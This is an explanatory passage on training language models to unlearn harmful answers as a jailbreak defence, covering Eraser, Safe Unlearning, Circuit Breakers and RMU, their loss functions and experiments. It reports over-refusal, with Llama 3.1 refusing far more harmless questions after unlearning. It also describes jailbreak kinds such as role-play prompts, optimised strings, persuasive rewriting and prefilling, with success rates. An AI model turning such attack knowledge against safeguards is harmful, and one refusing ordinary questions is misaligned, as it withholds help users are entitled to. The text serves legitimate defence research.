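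The shared style makes it harder to measure what the target has forgotten. Zhang and colleagues partly measured this by the target's perplexity on harmful answers generated by Lexi, which also generated the training answers. A rise in perplexity may therefore mean that the target has lost some knowledge, learned to avoid Lexi's phrasing, or both. Testing on answers from a second generator would help separate the two. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak tests don't have this weakness, because the target generates the answers itself.

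One answer per question is also enough only for some subjects. Zhang and colleagues compared two answers to a request for practical instructions and found that they shared many materials and steps, while two articles that denied the scale of the Armenian genocide used different arguments. Unlearning one set of instructions should therefore affect the other, but there are many ways to write propaganda, so a model that forgets one article can still write a different one. For such open-ended requests, a forget set probably needs several answers per question, preferably from more than one generator.

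Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of a model on six categories of harm and found that each version's protection depended largely on how close the test category was to its training data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A large forget set can therefore leave a model exposed if most of its examples concern the same few subjects.

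### What the papers leave out

These forget sets can't be rebuilt without guesswork. Zou and colleagues call their generator only "an uncensored LLM", and their description of the dataset omits its size and the prompts used to produce it. Lu and colleagues link to the repackaged copy of their model in a footnote but don't give the settings they used to generate answers. Zhang and colleagues name their model but not its version. None of the three groups reports how often the generator refused, evaded the question or made a mistake.

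The version matters because a publisher can replace a model's files without renaming the model. Hugging Face records each change to a model's repository, so researchers could identify the exact files by their commit hash.

These gaps make a failed replication hard to interpret. A second team might train the same target model by the same method, but choose its own uncensored model to generate the forget set, and get much weaker protection. The method may be less effective than it seemed, or the new generator may have refused more often or written vaguer answers. If the first team shares its finished forget set, others can repeat the training, but they can't tell how much the result depends on the original generator.

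An error rate would be the easiest missing figure to report. Zhang and colleagues had already read all their answers and only needed to count the ones they replaced. For a set the size of Eraser's, a random sample of 100 answers would be enough to estimate the share of refusals to within about ten percentage points.

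## How unlearning methods use the harmful responses

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each of which lowers a number called the loss. In ordinary training, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the text in the training data. Unlearning needs a loss that falls as the model moves away from a text, and methods define this loss differently. Eraser and Safe Unlearning make the words of a harmful answer less probable, while Circuit Breakers (Zou and colleagues) changes the internal activity that the answer produces in the model.

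Each loss is a sum of terms. L_f acts on the forget set, L_g preserves general abilities, and L_r preserves or teaches refusals. The letter x stands for a question and y for an answer. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and p_i is the probability the target model assigns to the i-th token of the answer, given the question and the earlier tokens.

### Gradient ascent

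The losses use the logarithm of a probability, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of this logarithm's average over the tokens of an answer, so an average of −0.59 gives a perplexity of e^0.59, or about 1.8.

The simplest way to unlearn an answer is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that each step lowers log p_i. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual justification. If a model learned a text by moving its weights one way, moving them the other way should roughly undo the learning and leave a model similar to one that never saw the text.

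This justification doesn't quite fit answers from an uncensored model. The target model never trained on those answers, so retraining it without them would produce the same model. Gradient ascent can help only if the answers resemble something the target learned elsewhere.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because it pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less likely. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes a token's score down with a force proportional to 1 − p_i, where p_i is the token's probability. If the target gives the next word of the sawing explanation a probability of 0.55, the force is 0.45, and it rises to 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 0.01.

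Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model drifts far from its original state and begins to write gibberish. In one of their tests, a model had to forget 1% of a set of 200 invented authors. Gradient ascent came closest to the goal at its sixth step, and then the results got drastically worse. A developer could stop the training early, but the researchers found no pattern in the best time to stop.

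Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Unlearning*, an earlier version of *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, that gradient ascent makes the harmful answer less likely without specifying what should become more likely instead. Eraser and Safe Unlearning both start from gradient ascent, but they restrain it and add examples of what the model should still be able to write.

### Eraser

In the Eraser paper, Lu and colleagues define the forget term as

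L_f = (1/N) × the sum of log p_i over all tokens of all harmful answers,

where N is the number of question-answer pairs. L_f is always negative, and training makes it more so. The harmful response supplies every token in this sum.

During this part of the training, the target receives T(x), the question x with random text before and after it. The random text changes on each pass through the forget set, so in five passes the target gets each question with five different surroundings. Many jailbreaks surround a question with other material, and Lu and colleagues wanted the answer to stay improbable whatever that material is. The method imitates jailbreaks that leave the question intact better than those that rewrite it, as the persuasive attacks do.

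The full loss is

L = Max(0, γ + L_f) + L_g + L_r.

Max takes the larger of the two values in the brackets, and γ (gamma) is a limit the developer sets, here 2. While L_f is above −2, the first term is positive and training can reduce it by unlearning more. When L_f reaches −2, the term becomes 0 and unlearning stops.

Suppose the target starts with a mean log-probability of −0.59 per token, which corresponds to the perplexity of 1.80 that Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 on the uncensored Lexi model's answers. The first term is then 2 − 0.59 = 1.41. Unlearning lowers the mean until it reaches −2. The perplexity is then e^2, or about 7.4, and the typical token probability has fallen from about 0.55 to about 0.14.

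This example assumes that L_f is a per-token average. That is an inference, because the printed formula sums over the tokens of an answer without dividing by their number. Under that formula, a 200-token answer would start at 200 × −0.59 = −118, far below −2, so the first term would be 0 from the beginning and the target would unlearn nothing. Lu and colleagues also plot L_f during a run without the cap, where it is around −3 when the AIM jailbreak stops working. These values are consistent with a per-token average but not with a sum over a whole answer.

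A model can have forgotten a secret even at a typical probability of 0.14, because that figure is an average over all the tokens. Common words such as "the" may stay probable while the words that reveal the secret become very improbable. The cap also applies to an average over many answers. If one answer has a mean of −3.4 and another is still at −0.6, they average −2 and unlearning stops, although the target has barely begun to forget the second answer. Lu and colleagues don't report how evenly the forgetting was spread.

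The other two terms compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Both process the same text, and at each token the loss measures the difference between their predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. For example, if the original gives "wood" a probability of 0.8 and "metal" 0.2, while the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Training a model to match another's probabilities is called distillation. It preserves more of the original's behavior than ordinary training on the same text would, because it also uses the probabilities that the original gives to words other than the next one in the text.

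L_g applies this comparison to the original model's answers to harmless questions about things named in the harmful responses. It therefore uses the names in those responses but not their instructions. L_r applies the comparison to the original model's refusals and does not use the harmful responses.

The refusal term, L_r, uses the plain question rather than T(x), so it trains the target model to refuse when someone asks plainly. The forget term trains the model to avoid the harmful response when the question is surrounded by other text, but no term directly trains it to refuse a disguised question. Eraser relies on refusals carrying over from the plain version, as they do in the example that Lu and colleagues print.

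Lu and colleagues capped only the unlearning term because they found unlearning much easier than preserving the model's abilities. If all training stopped when L_f reached −2, the model would keep any damage it had suffered by then. Because only one term is capped, the other two can continue to repair the damage. If the repairs make the harmful answers more probable again, L_f rises above −2 and unlearning resumes.

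The limit of γ = 2 came from an experiment with values from 1 to 5. General performance recovered fully only at 1 and 2, so 2 was the strongest setting without a measurable loss. This result comes from one target model and one forget set. A target that already assigned low probability to the generator's answers would reach −2 sooner and unlearn less, so the right value probably depends on both models.

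### Safe Unlearning

Safe Unlearning replaces the cap with a brake that tightens gradually. It borrows the brake from negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed as a remedy for catastrophic collapse. The forget term is

L_f = the average over the forget set of −log σ(−β × log(P / P_ref)).

P is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole harmful answer, and P_ref is the probability that the frozen original gives to it. The log ratio, log(P / P_ref), starts at 0 because the two models are identical at first, and it becomes negative as the answer becomes less probable. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (beta) is a positive number that the developer chooses.

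The loss starts at about 0.69, because σ(0) is 0.5. As the answer becomes less probable, the loss approaches 0 but can't go below it, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to this limit.

The brake is easier to see in the gradient, which determines how strongly each answer pushes on the weights. The push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by β, which is constant, and by σ(β × log ratio). This last factor is the weight that changes during training:

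| β × log ratio | Weight σ(β × log ratio) |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0.12 |
| −4 | 0.02 |

When β × log ratio reaches −2, an answer has lost about three quarters of its initial influence. Answers that are still probable under the target keep more of their influence, so training concentrates on what remains to be unlearned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues scale the loss so that the weight starts at 1 instead of 0.5, but it falls in the same proportion.

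β determines how early the weight starts to fall as an answer becomes less probable. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and β is 0.1. If the mean log-probability falls by 0.1 per token, the log ratio is −20 and β × log ratio is −2. The weight is then already down to 0.12, although each token has become only about 10% less probable. With a β of 0.01, the mean would have to fall by 1 per token to reach the same weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that NPO turns into plain gradient ascent as β approaches 0. They also prove, for a simple classifier, that the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

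The formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the answer's length also affects the loss. A 400-token answer reaches a log ratio of −20 when its log probability falls by an average of only 0.05 per token. With the loss as printed, unlearning therefore slows down earlier for long answers than for short ones, which could leave the long ones less thoroughly unlearned. Averaging the log ratio over the tokens would avoid this.

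Safe Unlearning's brake slows unlearning without stopping it. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, the perplexity of harmful answers rose from 3.2 to about 2.8 million with Safe Unlearning and to more than 10^20 with plain gradient ascent. Both figures are far above 7.4, where Eraser's cap takes effect. Gradient ascent with a cap like Eraser's raised the perplexity to 4.8 billion. The order was reversed on a Mistral model, where perplexity reached about 350,000 with the capped version and 940 million with Safe Unlearning. Both brakes prevent the extreme values of plain gradient ascent, but neither kept perplexity consistently lower than the other in these tests.

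Eraser's cap and Safe Unlearning's weight also treat answers borrowed from another model differently. Eraser's cap depends on the answers' current probability, so Eraser does not push them down further if the target model already assigns them a low enough probability on average. Safe Unlearning's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has moved from its starting value. A detail that the generator could produce and the target could not therefore gets the same initial weight as one the target could produce reliably. This is a disadvantage when the generator is very different from the target, but the weight is calculated separately for each answer, which avoids the problem of averaging.

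The full loss is

L = L_g + θ × L_r + α × L_f,

where θ (theta) and α (alpha) set the relative importance of the terms. L_r is the negative log-probability of a refusal to the harmful question, so training makes the refusal more probable. L_g does the same for helpful answers to harmless questions, without which the model could learn to refuse everything. Neither term uses the harmful responses.

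Retaining general abilities may even help the model forget. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave more weight to the harmless examples in their invented-authors test, forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 but had declined by 5. They suspected that the harmless examples preserve the ordinary form of an answer, so the forgetting term can act mainly on the facts. However, their test removed facts about people who don't exist, and the result may not hold for instructions for something harmful.

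The version of the method in *Safe Unlearning* trains on five harmful responses to each harmful question. The uncensored model writes 20 responses per question, and a program keeps the five that share the fewest word sequences. Training on several responses reduces the risk that the target model unlearns one wording but keeps the others. The questions are not wrapped in jailbreaks, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues expected different jailbreaks to draw on much the same harmful knowledge.

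### Direct preference optimization

NPO is a shortened form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for training models on human preferences. A developer can use it here by marking a refusal as preferred and the harmful response as rejected. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × (log ratio of the refusal − log ratio of the harmful response)).

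Each log ratio again compares the model in training with the original. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison implicitly constrains how far the model moves from the original. Leaving out the refusal term gives the NPO loss.

DPO rewards making the refusal more probable relative to the harmful response, which can happen even as both become less probable. If training makes the harmful response 1,000 times less probable and the refusal 10 times less probable, the loss improves because the refusal is now 100 times more probable relative to the harmful response. In preliminary experiments, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that DPO often lowered the probability of refusals, and jailbreak prompts then led to nonsense. Safe Unlearning avoids this problem by treating the two answers separately, so lowering the refusal's probability always makes L_r worse.

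### Circuit Breakers

As a model reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a representation. The list can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar content tend to produce arrows that point in similar directions. In a method they call representation rerouting, Zou and colleagues train the target so that the arrows for harmful text no longer point in their original directions.

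The forget term is

L_f = ReLU(cosine similarity of the original and the new representation).

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two representations, treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the original is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96 and the model has changed very little. If the new one is (−4, 3), the similarity is 0. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the loss cannot fall any further once the arrows are at a right angle.

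The loss uses the representations that the harmful response produces in the original model, not the probability of its words. Zou and colleagues expected this to work against jailbreaks they hadn't trained on, because different attacks have to lead the model through similar internal states to produce similar answers.

For harmless text, the term L_g measures the distance between the original and new representations, and training keeps it small. For example, a representation that moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5) adds a distance of 1. Unlike cosine similarity, this distance depends on length as well as direction, so harmless representations have to keep both. Refusals have no separate term and are included in the harmless examples when the target is Llama 3.

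The balance between the two terms changes during training:

L = c_f × L_f + c_g × L_g, with c_f = α × (1 − t/2T) and c_g = α × t/2T.

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α sets the overall strength. Zou and colleagues used 150 steps, with an α of 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. For Llama 3 the coefficients are:

| Step | c_f (harmful text) | c_g (harmless text) |
|---|---|---|
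| 1 | 9.97 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Almost ignoring harmless text at the start does little harm, because the new model begins as an exact copy of the original and there is no drift in the harmless representations to correct. They become more likely to drift as the harmful ones turn away, and by then c_g has grown. Even when the coefficients are equal at the end, the two terms don't necessarily have equal influence, because the forget term can never exceed 1 for a token, while the distance has no upper limit.

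Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small additional sets of weights, a technique called LoRA that Lu and colleagues also used. Training took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. They then gave the trained Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer. Its representations stayed close to the original model's at layer 5 but differed sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any text. The representation vectors also often became much longer, although the forget term did not require this.

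A model's representation of a piece of text depends on all the text before it, which helps explain why Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests when training models that refuse reliably, such as Llama 3. If the request stayed, the representations of the harmful answer might partly reflect the refusal the model would normally give. Training the model to change those representations could damage its refusals, while the states that a successful jailbreak produces might not change.

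When the forget set omits the request, training changes what the model does after a refusal has failed and leaves the refusal in place. Attackers create a similar situation by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. If the forget set does include a request, the loss applies to its tokens as well as the answer's.

A right angle still allows a great many directions, most of which don't correspond to any sensible text. Like gradient ascent, the loss therefore pushes the model away from harmful responses without specifying what it should produce instead. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that circuit breakers produced safe but meaningless responses more often than Safe Unlearning did. Zou and colleagues suggested steering harmful representations towards a refusal or the end of the text instead, but left this for later work.

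They also used the same harmful responses to train a small classifier, leaving the target model unchanged. The classifier learned to distinguish the representations of harmful answers from those of harmless ones, and they stopped the model when the classifier flagged a token. This could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers, but users of an open-weight model could switch the classifier off like any other filter.

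### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Circuit Breakers grew out of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method proposed with the WMDP benchmark for hazardous knowledge. RMU also changes representations, but it moves those of all harmful text toward the same arbitrary point. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the two terms of RMU's loss. The forget term measures the distance between a harmful passage's representation and c × u, where u is a random direction fixed throughout training and c sets how far along u the representation should go. The other term keeps the representations of harmless text close to their original values.

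*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) first proposed a method called CUT, which computed the direction instead of choosing it at random. CUT told the model that it was a novice in a subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the second representation from the first. This was meant to make the model respond to hazardous text as a novice would. The later version replaced this with a random direction, which is simpler but doesn't represent the difference between a novice and an expert.

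The distance c needs careful adjustment. Zou and colleagues preferred their own loss partly for this reason, and they couldn't get RMU's to work reliably in their setting. A variant, AdapRMU, sets c according to the size of the representation it has to move. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects instead that RMU disturbs a whole representation even where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in it.

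RMU's forget set consists of biology papers and documents about computer security, and its retain set is general text from Wikipedia. The researchers had also collected harmless texts on the same two subjects, but found that training on them let the model relearn some of what it was supposed to forget. With the general text, the model kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The researchers also conceded that RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers.

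### How realistic the harmful text must be

Eraser and Safe Unlearning need complete and realistic answers because every token of the response enters the loss. If the generator leaves the mirror out of the sawing trick, no term in the loss makes the mirror less probable, and the target model can forget it only if the effect spreads from related words. The wording should also be close to what the target might write itself, and each answer has to follow its own question. DPO has the same requirements and also needs a refusal for each question.

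Circuit Breakers needs text that puts the target model in the same state as giving a harmful answer would. An explanation with a wrong detail may do this almost as well as a correct one, since both read like someone revealing how to do something harmful. The answer doesn't always need its question, as the deleted requests show, but it must still resemble a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues stress that the result depends on how precisely the examples produce the intended representations. None of the three groups tested how much accuracy matters by comparing training on correct answers with training on deliberately incorrect answers to the same questions.

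RMU can work without answers, using only ordinary documents on the subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP's papers and documents as its forget set and compares new methods with both RMU and NPO.

If a refusal is included in the forget set by mistake, the terms of the loss conflict. In Safe Unlearning, L_f would lower the probability of that refusal, while L_r would raise the probability of a similar refusal to the same question. In Circuit Breakers, the forget term would turn the refusal's representations away from their original direction, while training on the retain set would keep the representations of other refusals in place.

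## What the experiments show

Eraser, Circuit Breakers and Safe Unlearning all made jailbreaks much less successful, with little loss of general ability. The main results date from 2024, and most of the models tested had seven or eight billion weights, so the results may not hold for the far larger models of 2026.

The success rates cannot be compared across studies, because each group chose its own questions, attacks and way of judging. Lu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted scores above 2 as successful attacks. Zou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used a classifier that comes with HarmBench, and Zou and colleagues also checked its verdicts by hand. Under either system, a model that produces gibberish will generally count as safe. A low success rate therefore shows that the model seldom produced harmful responses, but not that it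 has lost the ability to.

### Eraser

Lu and colleagues attacked Llama 2 in four ways, before and after unlearning. They also tested a rival defence, which trained the original model to refuse attack prompts that had worked on it. This training covered the first three attacks in the table but not the fourth.

| Attack on the AdvBench requests | Original model | Eraser | Training to refuse known jailbreaks |
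|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed role-play prompt | 19.61% | 0.57% | 0.00% |
| Prompts evolved by trial and error | 24.61% | 2.88% | 2.88% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 40.57% | 8.26% | 9.61% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 67.30% | 8.84% | 13.65% |

Out of 520 requests, the role-play prompt succeeded on 102 before unlearning and on 3 afterwards. Persuasive rewriting succeeded on 350 before and 46 afterwards. Results on the 417 newly written requests were similar, with no attack succeeding more than 8.15% of the time after unlearning. The researchers attributed the remaining successes to harmful knowledge that their forget set didn't cover.

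Judged by these rates alone, Eraser is only slightly better than training on known jailbreaks. Its advantage is clearer in preserving the model's general abilities and its willingness to answer harmless questions. Across seven general tests, the original model averaged 63.59, Eraser 63.76 and the refusal-trained model 61.31. Eraser's gain over the original is too small to count as an improvement. Lu and colleagues also asked 150 harmless questions about harmful subjects, such as the legal risks of a crime. The original refused 8.00% of them, Eraser 8.66% (one question more) and the refusal-trained model 48.99%.

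A third defence makes small numerical changes to a harmful request and trains the model to refuse it anyway. This reduced the success of the first three attacks, which leave the original request intact, to about 13% or less, but persuasive rewriting still succeeded 55.96% of the time. The researchers wanted to train on answers because training a model to recognise harmful requests has limited value when an attacker can rewrite them so that the model doesn't recognise them.

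Eraser combines unlearning with training on refusals. To test how much the refusal training contributes, Lu and colleagues removed the refusal term and repeated the role-play attack, which then succeeded on 2.88% of requests. That is 15 requests, compared with 3 for the full method and 102 without Eraser, so most of the protection against this attack came from other parts of the method. Leaving out the random text around the questions raised the rate similarly, to 3.84%. When they used the forget term alone, the attack never succeeded, but the general score fell to 62.24.

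### Whether the harmful content matters

Unlearning might protect a model only by making it worse at following instructions of any kind. To test this, Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with random tokens and ran two controls against the role-play prompt.

| Training | Success of the role-play prompt | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.61% | 63.59 |
| Full Eraser, harmful answers | 0.57% | 63.76 |
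| Full Eraser, random tokens | 19.03% | 63.61 |
| Forget term only, harmful answers | 0.00% | 62.24 |
| Forget term only, random tokens | 5.38% | 61.65 |

With random tokens, the full method left the model almost as easy to attack as before. The researchers took this as evidence that harmful answers contribute to the defence. In the other control, which used only the forget term, unlearning random tokens cut the attack success rate to 5.38%. Because the model's ability had also dropped by almost two points, they suspected that general damage caused the lower success rate. They also suspected that the full method's other terms repaired this damage, which removed the protection.

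Eraser's cap suggests a simpler explanation for the 19.03%: the model may never have unlearned anything, so it had no damage to repair. Llama 2 chooses among 32,000 tokens. If the random tokens were drawn evenly from all of them, no model could give them an average log-probability above about −10.4, because guessing evenly is the best possible strategy. Eraser stops unlearning once the log-probability falls to −2. So if the researchers left the cap unchanged, the forget term was 0 from the first step, and only the terms that hold the model close to the original were active.

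The two runs with only the forget term make a fairer comparison, since neither had a cap or any repairs. Unlearning harmful answers protected the model better than unlearning random tokens (0.00% against 5.38%) and damaged it less (62.24 against 61.65), so the content of the training text probably matters. But these are single runs against the attack that was weakest to begin with, and random tokens are meaningless as well as harmless. Fluent answers about cooking would be a better control. If unlearning them protected the model equally well, the harmful answers would be unnecessary.

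Circuit Breakers provides some further evidence that the choice of training text matters, since the method's protection was strongest for harms close to its training data.

The 5.38% also shows that making a model worse can be enough to produce a fairly low attack success rate, so the rates reported in other studies mean little without a test of general ability.

### Circuit Breakers

Zou and colleagues tested their method on HarmBench with plain requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, where a stronger model grades a chatbot's replies out of 10, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00.

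Some attacks succeeded more often than the averages suggest. An attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request still succeeded against Mistral 23.3% of the time, down from 69.5%. Llama 3 was most vulnerable to an attack that skips words and directly optimises the numbers the model receives as input. It succeeded 9.6% of the time, down from 80.4%. This attack requires access to the model's weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has.

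The method worked best against prefilling, whose success rate fell from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral and from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama 3. This is expected, since the method is meant to work after a refusal has failed.

For comparison, the researchers included a Mistral model whose makers had trained it to withstand optimised strings. These strings succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for Circuit Breakers. But two attacks that use another model to write the prompts succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time, and the Mistral model scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Like the refusal-trained Llama 2 in the Eraser study, it had learned to resist a particular attack but lost general ability.

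Circuit Breakers also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 such requests from real chatbot users, refusals rose from 10 to 17 for Mistral and from 11 to 31 for Llama 3. Deleting the harmful requests from the training data lowered the average success of six attacks on Llama 3 from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set reduced it further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

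A classifier trained on the same harmful answers worked almost as well as Circuit Breakers when used to block harmful output from an unmodified model. Averaged over plain requests and four of the attacks, the better of the two classifiers Zou and colleagues tried reduced the success rate for Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%, while Circuit Breakers reduced it to 11.2%. For Llama 3, the classifier reduced the rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, and Circuit Breakers reduced it to 3.1%. The attackers in this test did not try to deceive the classifier, so these results may overstate how well it works.

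The method also worked outside plain text. Attackers can slightly alter an image to make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. These attacks succeeded 91.0% of the time against an image-and-text model before training and 14.3% after. When the researchers forced an AI agent to begin a harmful action, the success rate fell from 82% before training to 14% after. All the text tests used single requests, so they don't cover an attacker who works towards a harmful answer over a long conversation.

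### The ripple effect

Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning also affects a model's answers to harmful questions outside the forget set, which they called the ripple effect. By analogy, a model that had unlearned how a magician saws an assistant in half could no longer explain how he makes her float. Without this effect, a developer would have to anticipate everything an attacker might ask, and a forget set can't contain every harmful question.

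The researchers trained on 100 harmful questions and tested on 100 others. The table gives the success rates on the questions that Llama 3.1 had not seen in training. "Refusals only" means the model learned to refuse the same 100 training questions without unlearning any harmful answers.

| Attack on unseen questions | No defence | Refusals only | Safe Unlearning | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
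| Plain request | 25.0% | 17.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Prompts evolved by trial and error | 91.0% | 78.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 73.0% | 68.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 80.0% | 69.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Prefilled opening | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0% | 0% |

With Safe Unlearning, the model was about as safe on unseen questions as on those it had trained on. For example, prompts refined by another model succeeded on 15% of unseen questions and 14% of seen ones. Mistral's gap on that attack was larger, at 26% against 17%, but its other results were similar. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models. In the largest, which has 32 billion weights, the success rate of optimised strings on unseen questions fell from 53% to 1%.

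The "no defence" model is Meta's released model after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the harmless conversations in their retain set, so that only the safety data would differ between the columns. They acknowledge that such fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. The table may therefore overstate how much unlearning would improve the released model, though the comparison between unlearning and refusals remains fair.

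The experiment shows that 100 harmful answers protect a model much more than 100 refusals do, but it doesn't show that a large and varied collection of refusals would fail. The refusals-only model was trained on just 100 plain questions and no jailbreaks. In the Eraser study, a model trained on refusals to jailbreaks did far better, even against an attack that was not in its training data.

### Why the protection spreads

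Zhang and colleagues attribute unlearning's advantage over refusal training to how the original model represents questions and answers internally. Plain harmful questions form a cluster, so a model that learns to refuse some of them will refuse others. Wrapping the questions in jailbreaks moves them out of that cluster, where the refusal training has little effect. The answers stay similar whichever jailbreak produced them, so unlearning the answers works against many jailbreaks at once.

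This explains the protection against new disguises of an old question. For new questions, the researchers point out that harmful answers on different subjects also cluster together, apart from harmless ones, and share steps and stock phrases. A theft and a fraud may both require a false identity, for example. Unlearning also affected words specific to the new subject. In one answer to an unseen question, the probability of such a word fell from 0.510 to about 0.00004.

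The clusters are suggestive, but they come from two-dimensional plots of representations with thousands of dimensions, and such plots can exaggerate how separate the groups are. The harmless answers were also responses to harmless questions, so the model may have separated the answers partly by subject rather than by whether they help someone do harm. Comparing the harmful answers with refusals or safety advice on the same dangerous subjects would have been a stricter test.

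A more recent study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), looked for the common element in the weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of several models and calculated how much each weight contributed to those answers. They excluded the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks and changed the most important of the rest to zero. Zeroing at most 0.001% of all weights, or about 80,000 of Llama 3.1's eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

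When Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using only one kind of harm, such as malware, the model also became less able to produce others, such as hate speech. They excluded training requests that belonged to both categories, so shared requests don't explain the result. The weights for different harms overlapped a lot with one another but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions. This supports the idea behind the ripple effect, that harmful answers on different subjects have something in common inside the model.

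It also suggests that the common element may not be knowledge, because the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Models that could no longer refuse often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, much as models trained with Circuit Breakers do. Orgad and colleagues concluded that they had disrupted the production of harmful answers and left most of the knowledge in place. If unlearning works in a similar way, the magician's model can no longer give away tricks but may still contain the knowledge of how they are done.

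That would help explain the ripple effect. It is hard to see why forgetting one secret should erase an unrelated one, but a general ability to reveal secrets could be lost all at once. The two studies' results don't fully match, though. Orgad and colleagues found the separation mainly in models with thorough safety training, and found none in a Mistral chat model after disabling its refusals. But Zhang and colleagues observed a strong ripple effect in Mistral. Either Zhang and colleagues' training created a separation that wasn't there before, or the effect has more than one cause.

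Orgad and colleagues largely restored harmful answers with further training. They also report that other researchers had found several earlier defences less robust than they seemed. Whatever its mechanism, this kind of forgetting may therefore not survive later modification or stronger attacks.

### Harms that unlearning reaches less well

The ripple effect is weakest for open-ended requests, which have many possible answers. Most of the requests that still drew harmful responses in Zhang and colleagues' tests were open-ended, such as one for an article arguing that disabled people burden the economy.

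To look for further gaps, the researchers took 240 questions from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and used optimised strings to attack a Llama 3.1 model that had undergone Safe Unlearning. The failures fell into two groups. In the first, the harm was implicit. For example, sorting people's profiles by nationality requires no dangerous knowledge, but the result can be discriminatory. In the second, the harm depended on context or policy. For example, the same instructions for building a chemical sprayer may serve a farmer or an attacker.

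Neither group has a secret that training could remove, so adding more harmful answers to the forget set might not help much. The test has only 15 questions in each of its 16 categories, so it can identify types of failure but can't measure them precisely.

### The cost in harmless answers

Safe Unlearning made Llama 3.1 refuse far more harmless questions, raising its refusal rate on 250 XSTest questions from 4.0% to 29.6%, or from 10 questions to 74. Mistral's rate rose only from 2.8% to 7.2%. Circuit Breakers showed the reverse pattern in the same experiments, with refusal rates of 5.2% on Llama 3.1 and 10.0% on Mistral. Unlearning harmful answers therefore doesn't always cause heavy over-refusal, but a developer can't predict it from the method alone.

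Zhang and colleagues also used 100 questions written by GPT-4o to check whether the models had lost harmless knowledge related to the harmful answers. For instance, if a harmful answer recommended a private network connection to hide from the police, the question might ask about its lawful uses. Llama 3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of the questions, and Mistral to 99%.

The 97% and the 29.6% come from the same kind of model and are compatible because they measure responses to different questions. XSTest questions use alarming words in innocent ways, such as asking how to kill a computer process, while the related questions use ordinary wording. The results suggest that the model kept its harmless knowledge but became more likely to refuse a question because of its wording. This distinction matters little to a user whose question goes unanswered, but it helps a developer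 because over-refusal is easier to correct than lost knowledge, for example by adding some XSTest-style questions to the retain set.

Harmless examples are essential in any case. Without the term that preserves ordinary answers, Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 3.23, while its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 67.4 to 66.3. The model kept most of its knowledge but became much worse at writing useful replies, and multiple-choice tests alone would not have shown most of that damage.

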